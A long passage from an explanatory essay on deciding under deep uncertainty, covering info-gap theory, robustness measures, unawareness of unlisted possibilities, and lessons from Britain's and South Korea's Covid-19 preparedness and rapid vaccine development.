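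But the quick programme works only if the change comes between years 5 and 15, a span of 10 of the 49 years in the ministry's range. The slow one works in 42 of them. The choice is also sensitive to the estimate. If the ministry had guessed 12 years instead of 10, the quick programme could withstand an error of only three years and the slow one an error of four, so the ministry would choose the slow one.

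Sniedovich's main objection in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* (2010) is that the method is inherently local. It tests a policy near one estimate, even when the planner admits that the estimate is poor and the range of possibilities is vast. He also argues that info-gap is a simple case of Wald's maximin and is equivalent to the *radius of stability*, a long-established measure of the smallest disturbance that makes a system fail.

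Ben-Haim rejects the comparison with maximin. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), on Sniedovich's website, quotes his reply that planners can choose a policy "without ever specifying how wrong the model actually is". The retraining example partly supports him. To apply maximin, the ministry would first have to say how early or late the change could come. Both programmes fail if it comes in one year, so if all failures are equally bad, maximin ranks them equally. The two methods can therefore require different information from planners even when they have the same mathematical form.

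The charge that info-gap is local is harder to answer. It is useful to know how large an error in the best available estimate a policy can withstand. But ranking policies this way makes most sense if small errors are much more likely than large ones, which is a judgement about probability. Sniedovich's side has a similar difficulty, because anyone who prefers the slow programme for covering 42 years instead of 10 needs some reason to treat each year alike.

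Info-gap seems best suited to problems where people have a decent estimate, such as how much vibration a machine part will have to withstand. It is less suited to forecasts of new technology. In the survey of AI researchers described earlier, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem was nearly 30 years too late. It would not have helped much to know that one plan could withstand an error of five years and another an error of two.

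### Different measures, different rankings

People who agree that robustness matters still have to choose how to measure it. In *Robustness Metrics*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) tested how much this choice matters by applying ten measures to the water supply of southern Adelaide in Australia, the operation of Lake Como in Italy, and flood protection on an invented river based on part of the Rhine delta. They left out info-gap because it is local and assumes that uncertainty about every factor grows at the same rate.

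The Adelaide case had 72 possible plans and 125 futures, Lake Como had 19 plans and 28 futures, and the invented river had 11 plans and 3,000 futures. The table gives the percentage of pairs of plans that two measures ranked in the same order. *Peakedness* measures how results are distributed across the futures.

| Measures compared | Adelaide water supply | Lake Como flooding | Lake Como irrigation | Invented river, flood damage |
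|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average result and minimax regret | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% |
| Maximin and minimax regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% |
| Worst result and best result | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% |
| Average result and peakedness | 9% | 45% | 24% | 40% |

The top row is reassuring because someone who cares about average results and someone who fears regret would rank the plans almost the same way. A plan can give very consistent results that are all bad, so the low figures in the bottom row are less alarming than they look.

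Ties under maximin help explain the 46% for Adelaide. Many of the plans had zero reliability in their worst future, meaning that supply fell short of demand every year. Maximin ranks all of these plans equally, while minimax regret can still separate them, so the two rules often differed without recommending opposite choices.

McPhail and colleagues found that robustness measures agree most when they combine results in similar ways and when one plan is better than another in most futures. If one plan is better in every future, the choice of measure doesn't matter. It matters when the ranking of plans changes from one future to the next, as it does for specific plans and general capacity in the worked table.

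Earlier comparisons were also mixed. McPhail and colleagues report that one study found that three approaches gave similar results, while several others found that the robustness measure used could change the decision. *How robust is a robust policy* used five measures to design policies for a more sustainable European energy system, and found that each emphasised different aspects of robustness.

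McPhail and colleagues suggest matching the measure of robustness to what is at stake. A city that could run out of water should check whether supply meets demand in severe futures. A council with a fixed budget for restoring a stream might reasonably look at average results. This is good advice, but it means people have to decide how cautious to be before they can call a policy robust. Two officials who disagree about caution can find support for different policies in the same simulations.

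### Framing the decision

One way to defend these methods is to treat them as practical procedures rather than as definitions of what makes a choice right. Thorstad takes this view of RDM in *General-Purpose Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* (2025), treating it as a heuristic that leaves out some information to make a decision manageable. It suits institutions because they can carry out long analyses, have to deliberate in groups, and need to explain their decisions. *How to think about an uncertain future*, a post on an effective altruism forum, similarly suggests that maximising expected value might be the right aim even if calculating it is often a poor way to choose.

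On this view, Savage's argument is a weaker objection, because a procedure can be useful even if it contains a hidden assumption. But people need evidence that a heuristic works. Mogensen and Thorstad note that there is very little such evidence for long-term policy, since RDM is recent and its results may take decades to appear. Experiments on how people use these tools can't provide it.

Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, argues that methods such as RDM and adaptive planning mainly help people frame a decision before they choose. Decision theorists usually start with a finished table of actions, possible futures and outcomes, and argue about how to choose from it. In practice, someone first has to think of the actions and decide which differences between futures matter. Helgeson suggests that this work becomes a larger share of the difficulty as uncertainty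 deepens.

He illustrates this with a simplified study of Boston's water supply. Analysts set a goal of meeting demand in full in 95% of years and worked out which changes in temperature and rainfall would make the existing reservoirs miss it. This reduced a vast number of possible climates to two futures, one too dry and one wet enough. The analysis made Broome's advice easier to follow, because officials had to estimate only the probability of the dry future instead of forecasting the region's weather in detail.

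Framing also has drawbacks. In a Californian water study that Helgeson describes, analysts used scenario discovery to reduce 16 uncertain factors to three and identify two groups of futures in which the basic plan tended to fail. Those groups contained 75% of the failures, but in one of them the plan succeeded 39% of the time. The analysts also defined the groups by the weaknesses of that one plan, so the groups may not be a fair basis for judging its rivals. One remedy is to repeat the analysis starting from each rival, but decision-makers then have to choose between several different tables.

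## Can anyone prepare for possibilities nobody has thought of?

Even a careful decision table has columns only for futures that someone has thought of. In the 1920s, prickly pear, a cactus from the Americas, was overrunning farmland in eastern Australia, and officials considered releasing a moth that eats it. A simple table would have one column for the moth killing the cactus and another for it failing to. Steele and Stefánsson point out in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) that this omits the possibility that the moth would eat native plants and become a pest itself. The moth destroyed the cactus, but the cane toads that Australians released in 1935 to eat beetles became one of the country's worst pests.

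Philosophers and economists use *unawareness* to mean not having conceived of a possibility, as opposed to being unsure how likely it is. Steele and Stefánsson also include lapses, such as when someone knows about a danger but doesn't think of it while deciding.

Nobody can list the possibilities they are unaware of, but people learn where surprises are common. A biologist can't say how a newly imported insect will surprise us, but knows that imported species have often had effects nobody had imagined. Steele and Stefánsson think people should expect surprises in new or complex situations, and they give radical technological change as a prime example of both.

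### Two ways to discover a possibility

Suppose a tenant is deciding whether to buy a flat because the rent might go up. At first the tenant considers two futures, one where the rent rises and one where it doesn't. The tenant then realises that the landlord might sell the flat. This adds a third future that is incompatible with the other two, which Steele and Stefánsson call *expansion*. Next the tenant realises that interest rates might rise. This splits each of the three futures in two, which they call *refinement*.

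If a government had listed only an engineered pathogen, sudden job losses and slow change, thinking of broken encryption would be an expansion. Realising that the pathogen might attack crops instead of people would be a refinement.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for adjusting probabilities after either kind of discovery, which they called *Reverse Bayesianism*. In ordinary Bayesian learning, evidence rules some possibilities out, and the survivors keep their relative odds. Karni and Vierø applied the same idea when possibilities come in:

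P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

P is the probability before the discovery and P⁺ the probability after it. A and B are two possibilities the person already had in mind, and they can't both be true. Suppose officials give the pathogen 20%, job losses 40% and slow change 40%. They then think of broken encryption and give it 10%. Under the rule, the others shrink to 18%, 36% and 36%, so job losses are still twice as likely as the pathogen.

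Steele and Stefánsson allow that the rule may work in restricted settings but reject it as a general one. In one of their counterexamples, your partner has told you she is working late, but you see her enter your best friend's house. You conclude that they are probably having an affair rather than just being good friends. Someone then suggests that they might be planning your surprise party. An affair now seems less likely relative to friendship, so the ratio has changed, and this is not irrational.

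A defender could divide the change into two steps, first adding the party to your list with the old ratios intact and then revising the ratios. Steele and Stefánsson answer that nothing would prompt the second step, since you have seen nothing new. In the book review *Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson. Beyond Uncertainty*, Elmitt (2023) draws out a more general reason for their view. In Steele and Stefánsson's model, each claim is the set of detailed possibilities in which it is true. A discovery changes that set, so it may affect the probability of any claim.

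A new idea can change how a government sees old dangers. When officials first realize that criminals might use AI agents to order laboratory supplies, they will probably raise their estimate of the odds of a pathogen attack relative to the odds of job losses. So they can't just add the new possibility to their list and reduce the probabilities of the others in proportion.

### A column for everything else

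A planner who expects surprises can add a column to the decision table for possibilities they suspect are missing but can't describe. Steele and Stefánsson call this column a *subjective catch-all*. They apply it to a plan to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policymaker might judge spraying better in every listed future and still decide against it, because side effects nobody has thought of seem bad enough to outweigh the benefits in those futures. Steele and Stefánsson treat this as ordinary expected-value reasoning with one more column.

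The worked table of three programmes can also have such a column. Suppose officials think the pathogen has a 60% chance among the listed futures, with the rest spread evenly. The pathogen plan then has an expected score of 66, and general capacity has about 59. The officials should choose the pathogen plan if the list is complete. Otherwise, the choice also depends on how likely the unlisted futures are and how the two programmes compare in them.

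| General capacity's lead in unlisted futures | General capacity is better overall if the chance of an unlisted future is above |
|---|---|
| 40 points | about 15% |
| 20 points | about 27% |
| 10 points | about 42% |
| None | never |

The 40 points in the first row is general capacity's lead when someone breaks encryption, a danger that neither specific plan addresses.

### Can the unknown have a probability?

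Many philosophers doubt that anyone can estimate the chance of a future nobody has thought of. People usually judge a hypothesis by how well it fits the evidence, but "none of the above" yields no predictions to compare with the evidence.

De Canson (2024) replies in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that you can know useful things about a possibility without knowing what it is. Suppose a friend gives you a wrapped book, and the only kinds of book you can think of are novels and poetry. If the friend loves experimental literature, you have good reason to think the book is something else. Likewise, a physicist who knows how many past theories failed has reason to expect that the true theory is one nobody has written yet. Possibilities you can name can be just as hard to assess. You may know what novels and poems are but have no idea which your friend would choose.

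De Canson defends orthodox Bayesianism, in which the full range of possibilities never changes. "Something else" is on the list from the start, and every discovery only refines the list. When you learn that short stories exist, for example, you split "something else" into short stories and the remainder. Steele and Stefánsson object that nobody can grasp a category that contains every other way the world might be, and that some people have no idea they are missing anything. But on either view, a government that knows its list is incomplete would add a column for "something else".

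The river town's council could also make a rough estimate of how likely an emergency is to be of a kind missing from its plans. If it found that six of its last 30 emergencies were of kinds missing from its plans at the time, it might start from 20%.

Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, explains that the English economist G. L. S. Shackle accepted the idea of a "residual hypothesis" for everything unknown but refused to give it a probability, because he thought there was no way to know how much to reserve. Probabilities have to add up to 100%, so an analyst who reserves 5% for the unknown and later discovers three new dangers that deserve 5% each must take at least 10 percentage points from the dangers already listed. Policymakers may then stop paying attention to a serious danger even if nothing about it has changed. Derbyshire adds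 that people tend to reserve too little.

Shackle instead rated each possibility by how surprised someone would be if it happened. Several incompatible possibilities can all be rated zero, meaning no surprise. The ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total, so someone can add a new danger to the list without changing the other ratings.

His deeper reason was that some decisions create possibilities that did not exist before. When a company launches a new kind of product, its rivals respond, other firms respond to them, and the resulting market may contain things nobody could have listed beforehand.

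De Canson seems right about the council, whose emergencies keep coming from roughly the same sources. Shackle's worry is more serious for a technology that changes the economy, because the rate of past surprises may be a poor guide to the next decade. But his ratings don't replace probabilities very well. If officials would be unsurprised by a pathogen, by job losses and by something unknown, they can't use the ratings to decide how much to spend on each. They may do better with a wide range of probabilities. If they put the chance of an unlisted future between 20% and 50%, and general capacity leads by 40 points in such a future, they can choose it without a more exact figure.

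### From listed futures to unlisted ones

The size of that lead is harder to estimate. The case for general capacity assumes that a policy that does well in the futures people can list will also do well in the ones they can't.

*Inductive reasoning about unawareness* (Grant and Quiggin, 2012) showed that in standard formal models people can't believe they have overlooked something, because they reason only about the courses of events they have in mind. Real people can come to believe it through experience. Everyone has repeatedly thought of things that had not occurred to them before, and so has reason to expect this to happen again. Everyone can also see that other people are overlooking something, and it would be odd to be the only exception.

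This is a good argument for expecting surprises, but it doesn't show which policies will cope with them. Mogensen and Thorstad cite Grant and Quiggin when they raise the inference from known to unknown futures, but they hesitate to endorse it.

Someone who makes that inference is treating the list as a sample of all possible futures. It is a poor sample because people list what happened recently, what is easy to picture and what they find interesting. Planners have often also adjusted the policy until it worked in every listed scenario. If the council does this with its 50 emergencies, success in those 50 is weak evidence that its plans would work in a 51st, much as a student's marks mean less if the student has already seen the exam.

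The inference is strongest when unlisted dangers resemble listed ones in what they damage. Emergencies may have countless causes, but most do harm in a few familiar ways: they cut off power or water, injure people, drive them from their homes or stop their income. A generator helps in a power cut whether the cause is a flood, a solar storm or something nobody has imagined. A council that has tested its preparations against each kind of damage has therefore covered many causes it never considered.

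General preparation fails when the damage is of a new kind. The early industrialists could have insured their factories against fire and kept cash for a bad year. Neither precaution would have done anything about the greenhouse effect, which they did not know they were adding to.

The inference also fails when harm comes through the capacity itself. The river town's council set up a system to reach every household by phone. If someone takes control of the system and orders everyone onto a flooded road, the town is worse off than it would be without it.

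Suppose general capacity leads the pathogen plan by 40 points in unlisted futures with familiar damage and trails it by 20 in the rest. If three-quarters of unlisted futures do familiar damage, general capacity leads by 25 points on average. If half do, it leads by 10, and if a third do, the two plans tie. Two officials who disagree about general capacity may therefore be disagreeing about how often surprises will do familiar damage.

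### Why should surprises favour flexibility?

Some philosophers think nobody can say whether effects we haven't thought of count for or against an option. Australia introduced both the cactus moth and the cane toad as biological controls, but the moth cleared invasive prickly pear while the toad became a pest. Even a reserve fund, which keeps a town's options open, might save the town or attract a thief. If unknown effects could favour any choice, it is not obvious why they should favour keeping options open.

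DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, raises a version of this problem for people who want to do the most good for everyone, wherever and whenever they live. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates the argument in three premises. First, such a person has an impartial reason to prefer one action to another only if they have reason to expect its total consequences to be better. Second, they have no reason to expect this if they understand the consequences too vaguely. Third, everyone's understanding of consequences on that scale is too vague. He concludes that such a person has no impartial reason to prefer any action to any other.

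DiGiovanni uses ranges of expected value instead of single figures, and suspends judgement unless one option is better on every reasonable way of filling in the details. In the worked example, suppose the chance of an unlisted future is 20%, and general capacity could score anywhere from 20 points worse than the plan to 40 points better in that future. Its overall expected score is then between about 10 points lower and 2 points higher than the plan's. By his standard, the officials can't say which programme is better.

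The philosopher William MacAskill and the AI researcher Nate Soares reply that since nobody knows which way the unknown effects point, people should treat them as cancelling out. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing the direction is no reason to assume an exact balance. Even if the effects do cancel out, that doesn't support building general capacity, because officials should then choose by the listed futures alone, which in the example favor the pathogen plan.

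Another AI researcher, Richard Ngo, points out that people overlook things in everyday decisions too, and nobody thinks they are clueless about those. DiGiovanni accepts this, but thinks people can trust their judgement when they understand how their actions produce results and have succeeded in similar cases. A town preparing for emergencies over the next 20 years meets that standard far better than someone trying to improve the future of the universe. In *The Train to Arbitraryland*, a critique written as a story, a character complains that DiGiovanni never says who "we" are in his conclusion. His argument is much less of a problem if "we" are a council answerable to its residents.

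Others would leave out effects they can't compare. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) describes a proposal by Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé to set aside everyone for whom it is unclear which option is better, then weigh the effects on the rest. The council could compare its programmes by their effects on people now living in the town and ignore effects in the year 3000. *Musings on non-consequentialist altruism under deep unawareness* quotes the writer Magnus Vinding, who similarly holds that we would be right to help a stranger in torment even if we couldn't say whether this improved the world overall. Both positions are reasonable for a government, but someone who cares as much about the distant future as about the present has to explain why the effects they set aside don't matter.

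None of these replies favours flexibility in particular. Option value is a better reason for it, and doesn't depend on knowing which way a surprise will go. Suppose an unforeseen effect is equally likely to add 50 points to a project's value or take 50 away. For a government that has committed itself to the project, the effect adds nothing on average. If the government can instead cancel without loss once it sees the effect, it avoids the bad outcome and gains 25 points on average. If it notices only half of the bad effects in time, it still gains 12.5 points on average.

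Being able to cancel is no longer an advantage if it costs more than this, or if the harm is irreversible by the time anyone sees it. The means of changing course can also be dangerous. A government that gives itself the power to shut down every computer network within an hour can respond to many surprises, but a hostile successor or a hacker could use the same power. DiGiovanni could add that every response has unforeseen effects of its own. People in a town can usually see those effects and respond again, but when the effects take centuries to appear, the people who made the choice never find out.

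### Searching, saving and limiting the damage

Planners can shrink the catch-all by identifying some of the possibilities in it. Mogensen and Thorstad note that RDM already helps with this, because participants keep adding new futures and policies during the analysis. After finishing its plans, the council could also ask outsiders, such as a nurse, an electrician and a burglar, to write ten emergencies. It should then test the plans against them without adjusting the plans first. Since nobody designed the plans around these ten, the results would be better evidence of how the plans handle unlisted dangers than another success on the old list. DiGiovanni suggests a similar test on a larger scale, comparing how well forecasting methods have held up in fields where people often made discoveries that changed their overall understanding.

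An ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives no value to a search for unknown hazards. Suppose a project would earn 10 and its known hazards would cost 2 on average, so it is worth 8. A study that might reveal unknown hazards costs 1. An official who considers only the known hazards would approve the project with or without the study, so paying for it seems to reduce the project's value from 8 to 7 with no benefit.

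Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, use a model like this to defend precaution in fields where past surprises have been bad. A strict version of their rule rejects anything that could bring a bad surprise when a safe alternative exists. This is too strict because it rejects even the study, which could end with the project cancelled and a loss of 1. Their milder version allows a project that has a fallback limiting the loss. Here the government does the study, then goes ahead and gains 7 if the study finds nothing, or cancels and loses 1 if it finds a serious hazard. Grant and Quiggin prove that if the most a project can lose is less than what it would otherwise gain, and a bad surprise is less likely than not, going ahead with such a fallback has a better average outcome than refusing.

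The model assumes that the study finds every hazard, but real studies can miss some. A developer who keeps the profits while others suffer the damage has no reason to look for hazards. A regulator can make the developer look by requiring a study before approving anything.

For surprises that no study finds, a government needs reserves it hasn't committed to any purpose. Money is the most adaptable reserve because it can buy whatever turns out to be missing, as long as someone is selling it and the banks are working. If someone breaks the encryption that protects banks, a local council with its whole fund in one account may be unable to spend any of it. Some of the reserve should therefore be in other forms, such as fuel, food, spare parts and people with time available. In ordinary years, keeping these reserves leaves less money for things like repairing a school roof.

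A government can also limit how much fails at once, without knowing what the failure will be. Suppose it is replacing the software that pays pensions. If it switches one of ten regions first and waits three months, an error nobody imagined will leave a tenth of pensioners unpaid instead of all of them. The other nine regions get the benefits of the new software three months late. This works only if the error shows up within three months and stays in the first region, as software errors often do. Starting in one region would not contain a problem with a newly released moth, because the moths will fly to neighboring regions.

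## What did Covid-19 show about the two kinds of preparation?

In 2019 many people thought Britain was among the countries best prepared for a pandemic. It had a national strategy, a stockpile of protective equipment and more than a decade of practice exercises. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, the retired judge Heather Hallett concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Her evidence shows that it was also not ready for the pandemic it had planned for.

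### Two scenarios with nothing in between

British officials kept a classified list of national risks and wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each, meaning a severe but plausible version of the event. For infectious diseases they used two scenarios, one for pandemic influenza and one for an outbreak of another emerging disease.

| Year of assessment | Deaths in the influenza scenario | Deaths in the other scenario |
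|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

Britain had recorded more than 235,000 deaths involving Covid-19 by the end of 2023, according to The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*. This number is only roughly comparable with the influenza figure in the table, because lockdowns and vaccines reduced Covid-19 deaths, while the influenza figure assumed no countermeasures. But no scenario described a new disease that could kill hundreds of thousands of people.

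Officials had good reasons to worry most about influenza. In Hallett's list of past outbreaks, it caused all five respiratory pandemics between 1918 and 2009. A 2018 briefing for the health secretary put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year, or about 26% over ten years.

Their reasons for expecting so few deaths from anything else were weaker. The health department based that scenario on SARS, a coronavirus that infected about 8,100 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003 and killed 774. People with SARS rarely spread it before they felt ill, so health workers could stop it by tracing patients' contacts. In 2013 the department's expert committee called another such outbreak probable but said nobody could yet estimate its impact. The department used the SARS figures anyway, so its worst case was close to a repeat of SARS.

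The two scenarios led officials to prepare differently. The 2011 influenza strategy assumed that half the population would fall ill and up to 2.5% of them would die, or up to about 837,500 deaths in a population of 67 million. It also assumed that nobody could stop the virus from spreading, so officials planned to treat the sick, keep services running and manage the dead.

For diseases other than influenza, planners intended to find cases, trace contacts and isolate patients, but only on a small scale. England set up four two-bed treatment centres for dangerous airborne diseases. Public Health England, the agency responsible for disease control, expected a few hundred cases at most. Covid-19 required testing, tracing and isolation for millions of people. Ministers abandoned the influenza strategy, improvised a lockdown and built a mass testing system from scratch.

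### Could officials have foreseen it?

The Inquiry found that they could. SARS had spread to many countries, and MERS, a deadlier coronavirus, had caused a large outbreak in South Korea in 2015. The World Health Organization (WHO) put both on its lists of urgent research priorities in 2017 and 2018. The Inquiry called the lack of a scenario for a coronavirus pandemic "a fundamental error".

Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's contingency planning from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that nobody could reasonably plan for everything. The system was meant to use scenarios to identify useful capabilities, then adapt those capabilities to whatever happened. Her office had too few staff to write many pandemic scenarios. Christopher Wormald, the most senior official in the health department, said "we were overreliant on plans, period" and that the department now thinks more about flexible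 capabilities.

Hammond was right that a government can't write a plan for every disease, but the system she described still depended on its scenarios, because officials used them to decide how much of each capability to build. A tracing team meant for an outbreak with 200 deaths can't adapt to one with 200,000. One more scenario, in which a new respiratory virus spreads before people feel ill, would have exposed that gap.

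The Inquiry knew in hindsight which missing scenario mattered. In 2018 an official could have named several neglected dangers, and staff who worked on one would have had less time for the others. Still, two new coronaviruses had caused deadly outbreaks within about a decade of each other. Officials could not have predicted the details of Covid-19, but those outbreaks were a strong reason to consider a pandemic of that kind.

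Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, thought that planning for the wrong disease was a smaller mistake than assuming that nobody could stop a pandemic from spreading. If he was right, a coronavirus scenario based on the same assumption would have done little good. An influenza plan to stop transmission would have required many of the tests, tracers and isolation facilities that Britain lacked in 2020. Hancock had reason to blame the strategy, since he had left it unchanged for 18 months, but his argument is plausible. Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed, adding that a government also needs a plan for when containment fails.

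### Foresight, capacity and unfinished work

In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for an influenza pandemic, the danger Britain considered most serious. The organisers concluded that Britain's plans and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. They identified 22 lessons, including the lack of spare capacity in hospitals and social care. By June 2020, work on 14 of the 22 was still incomplete.

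Eight months before Cygnus, officials had rehearsed a MERS outbreak in Exercise Alice. They discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people and agreed on 12 actions, including writing a briefing paper on the Korean response and comparing quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and nobody completed the paper or the comparison.

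| What went wrong | Failure of foresight or capacity? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No scenario for a coronavirus pandemic | Foresight | SARS, MERS and the WHO's lists had pointed to the danger |
| No analysis of when to impose a lockdown or what it would cost | Foresight | The Treasury had not imagined asking everyone to stay at home for months |
| No way to expand testing and tracing | Both | Officials expected few cases, but some had warned about laboratory capacity in 2017 |
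| Too little spare capacity in hospitals and social care | Capacity | Cygnus had revealed the problem in 2016 |
| Local shortages of protective equipment | Capacity | National stocks never ran out, but some staff could not get the right equipment |

Better foresight might have corrected the first two failures, but it would not have been enough for the last two, because officials already knew that hospitals had little room and that staff would need protective equipment. Philip Mortimer, a former head of virology at the public health laboratories, had warned in 2003 that money spent in a hurry during each scare does not build lasting infrastructure.

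The work was unfinished partly because officials moved staff from pandemic planning to Operation Yellowhammer in 2018 and 2019, to prepare for Britain to leave the European Union without a withdrawal agreement. But some of that preparation helped when Covid-19 came. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff, increased its stocks of critical medicines and learned more about its supply chains. The minister Oliver Dowden claimed that this had made Britain "match fit", which is hard to accept given how much pandemic work had stopped. Still, Yellowhammer shows that a specific plan can produce useful general capacity while taking staff from another plan.

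The ability to borrow was useful too. George Osborne, a former chancellor, argued that the government could support people through the pandemic only because its finances were sound enough for it to borrow. The Inquiry put the estimated cost at more than £376 billion. It agreed that a flexible budget matters but thought the Treasury should also have worked out its main options beforehand. Because the Treasury had not, officials had to design wage support and business loans during the emergency.

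### Did preparedness scores predict deaths?

In October 2019, weeks before the first known cases of Covid-19, American researchers published the Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States ranked first and Britain second, and both later suffered heavy losses.

Early research seemed to show that the scores were useless. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared two sets of scores with the deaths each country had reported by July 2020. The Joint External Evaluation is a voluntary review organised by the WHO. Countries with higher scores tended to report slightly more deaths, not fewer, though the correlations were weak, at 0.31 and 0.37.

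Reported deaths are a poor measure, however, because well-prepared countries also count deaths more completely. Suppose one country loses 1,000 people per million and records 90% of those deaths, while another loses 2,000 and records 30%. The first reports 900 deaths per million and the second 600, so the country with fewer deaths looks worse. Rich countries also have older populations, and Covid-19 was far more dangerous to the old.

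*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* measured how much these two problems matter. Among countries with similar incomes, 300 days after their first case, a preparedness score 10% higher was associated with 3% more reported deaths. After the researchers corrected for missing records, it was associated with 7% fewer deaths, and after they also adjusted for age, 10% fewer. Even the last result is uncertain, with plausible values ranging from a reduction of about 19% to no effect.

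The result also depends on when countries are compared. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) looked at Britain and the larger countries of the European Union. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores had higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). The relationship had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it had reversed, to −0.55. An outbreak that reached well-connected countries first could produce the early pattern, whatever those countries had done to prepare.

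But the largest of these comparisons, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), found no meaningful relationship between any of 12 preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. It covered 177 countries up to September 2021, and also tested seven measures of health care and ten social and political conditions. The paper adjusted both outcomes for things governments can't quickly change, such as age, climate and income.

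Age explained about 47% of the differences between countries in the share of infected people who died. Countries with less corruption and more trust in government and between people had lower infection rates. If the relationship is causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust between people would have cut infections by about 40%, and doing the same for trust in government by about 13%.

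Bollyky and colleagues based those figures on modelled estimates because many countries tested too few people to know how many were infected. Countries with more trust may also have had other advantages that lowered their infection rates, and most of the variation in those rates remained unexplained.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, counted all deaths above the number expected from earlier trends, to avoid the problem of missing Covid-19 diagnoses. In 59 countries, higher scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But the relationship was weaker among rich countries alone and among middle-income countries alone. A high score was largely a sign that a country was rich and well governed.

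Two of the index's six parts were still associated with fewer deaths in 2021: early detection of outbreaks, and a "risk environment" measure that includes political stability. But Jang and colleagues used the 2021 edition of the index, so their result doesn't test a forecast made before the pandemic. Their sample also leans towards richer countries.

These studies can't settle whether general capacity is better than specific plans, because each index combines the two. They do suggest that some of the most useful capacities, such as competent government and public trust, are very general, though a government can't buy trust as it can ventilators. The scores also counted capacities without showing what they could handle. The Inquiry pointed out that anyone asking what Britain was prepared for could only have been referred to its 2011 strategy.

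### South Korea after MERS

South Korea benefited much more from preparing for one disease. In May 2015 a traveller brought MERS into the country. The outbreak spread mainly through hospitals, and *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* reports 186 cases and 38 deaths.

Testing was one of the main problems. *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2025) describes how South Korea's national disease control agency at first ran every test itself. When it needed help from hospitals and private laboratories, they had no approved test to use. They had to use products sold only for research, and finding out which were reliable took time.

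The government then created a way to approve tests quickly in an emergency and set up a permanent group of officials and private experts. According to *Comparison of the efficacy of COVID-19 responses*, the government also added isolation rooms to the emergency departments of major hospitals, trained their staff and moved testing from the central laboratory to regional ones.

The new approval system was first used in 2016 for Zika, a mosquito-borne virus. Approving tests and bringing in private laboratories took about 60 days then, compared with ten for Covid-19. On 28 January 2020, when South Korea had four known patients, the agency invited companies to submit tests. The next day it published its own testing method for them to copy. It approved the first test on 4 February, and 47 medical institutions began testing on 7 February. Daily capacity rose from 2,000 tests to 20,000. Less than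 two weeks after testing began, the agency discovered a large outbreak at a church in Daegu and could start testing about 9,000 of its members.

This worked because the emergency system could be used for diseases other than MERS. Tests for MERS, Zika and Covid-19 all use PCR to detect the virus's genetic material, so a company can adapt a test for one virus to another by changing the sequence it detects. The officials and laboratories had also practised together. Park and colleagues warn that a test would take longer if the pathogen were completely unfamiliar or if South Korea had to import the test.

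Other preparations were less useful against Covid-19. *COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea* explains that the reforms after 2015 dealt mainly with hospital outbreaks, so the government needed new rules on social distancing and more help for vulnerable people when Covid-19 spread through the wider population. *COVID-19 in South Korea*, written early in the pandemic, reports that many experts thought the preparations had fallen short, partly because the government had not built specialist hospitals for infectious diseases.

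Park and colleagues work for the agency whose record they describe, and South Korea had other advantages. People remembered MERS, and many already wore masks against air pollution. But neither advantage would explain how laboratories could start testing so quickly. Greater urgency may explain some of the fall from 60 days to ten, though practice with Zika is a more convincing explanation for most of it.

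Nobody in South Korea had predicted Covid-19, but the country had used what it learned from an earlier MERS outbreak to build up its laboratories and pass laws. British officials had studied the same outbreak, but much of what they learned went no further than an exercise report.

### Why the vaccines came so quickly

The first Covid-19 vaccines depended on both general technology and years of work on particular viruses. The general technology was messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. An mRNA vaccine causes the body's cells to make a harmless piece of a virus, which the immune system learns to recognise. Vaccine makers can target a new virus by changing the instructions and keeping most of the manufacturing process the same. Researchers had spent decades working out how to stop the body from reacting badly to the mRNA and how to deliver it inside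 tiny particles of fat.

They still had to know which piece of the virus to use. A coronavirus enters cells using a surface protein called the *spike*, which changes shape in the process. The most useful antibodies bind to the earlier shape, but the spike easily flips into the later one. In 2017 researchers working on MERS showed that changing two of the spike's building blocks held it in the earlier shape.

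Chinese scientists released the genome of the new virus in January 2020, and the American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health chose a vaccine design within days. The first volunteer received the vaccine on 16 March. Britain authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine, which used the same two changes to the virus's spike protein, on 2 December. In large trials, both vaccines prevented about 95% of cases of illness.

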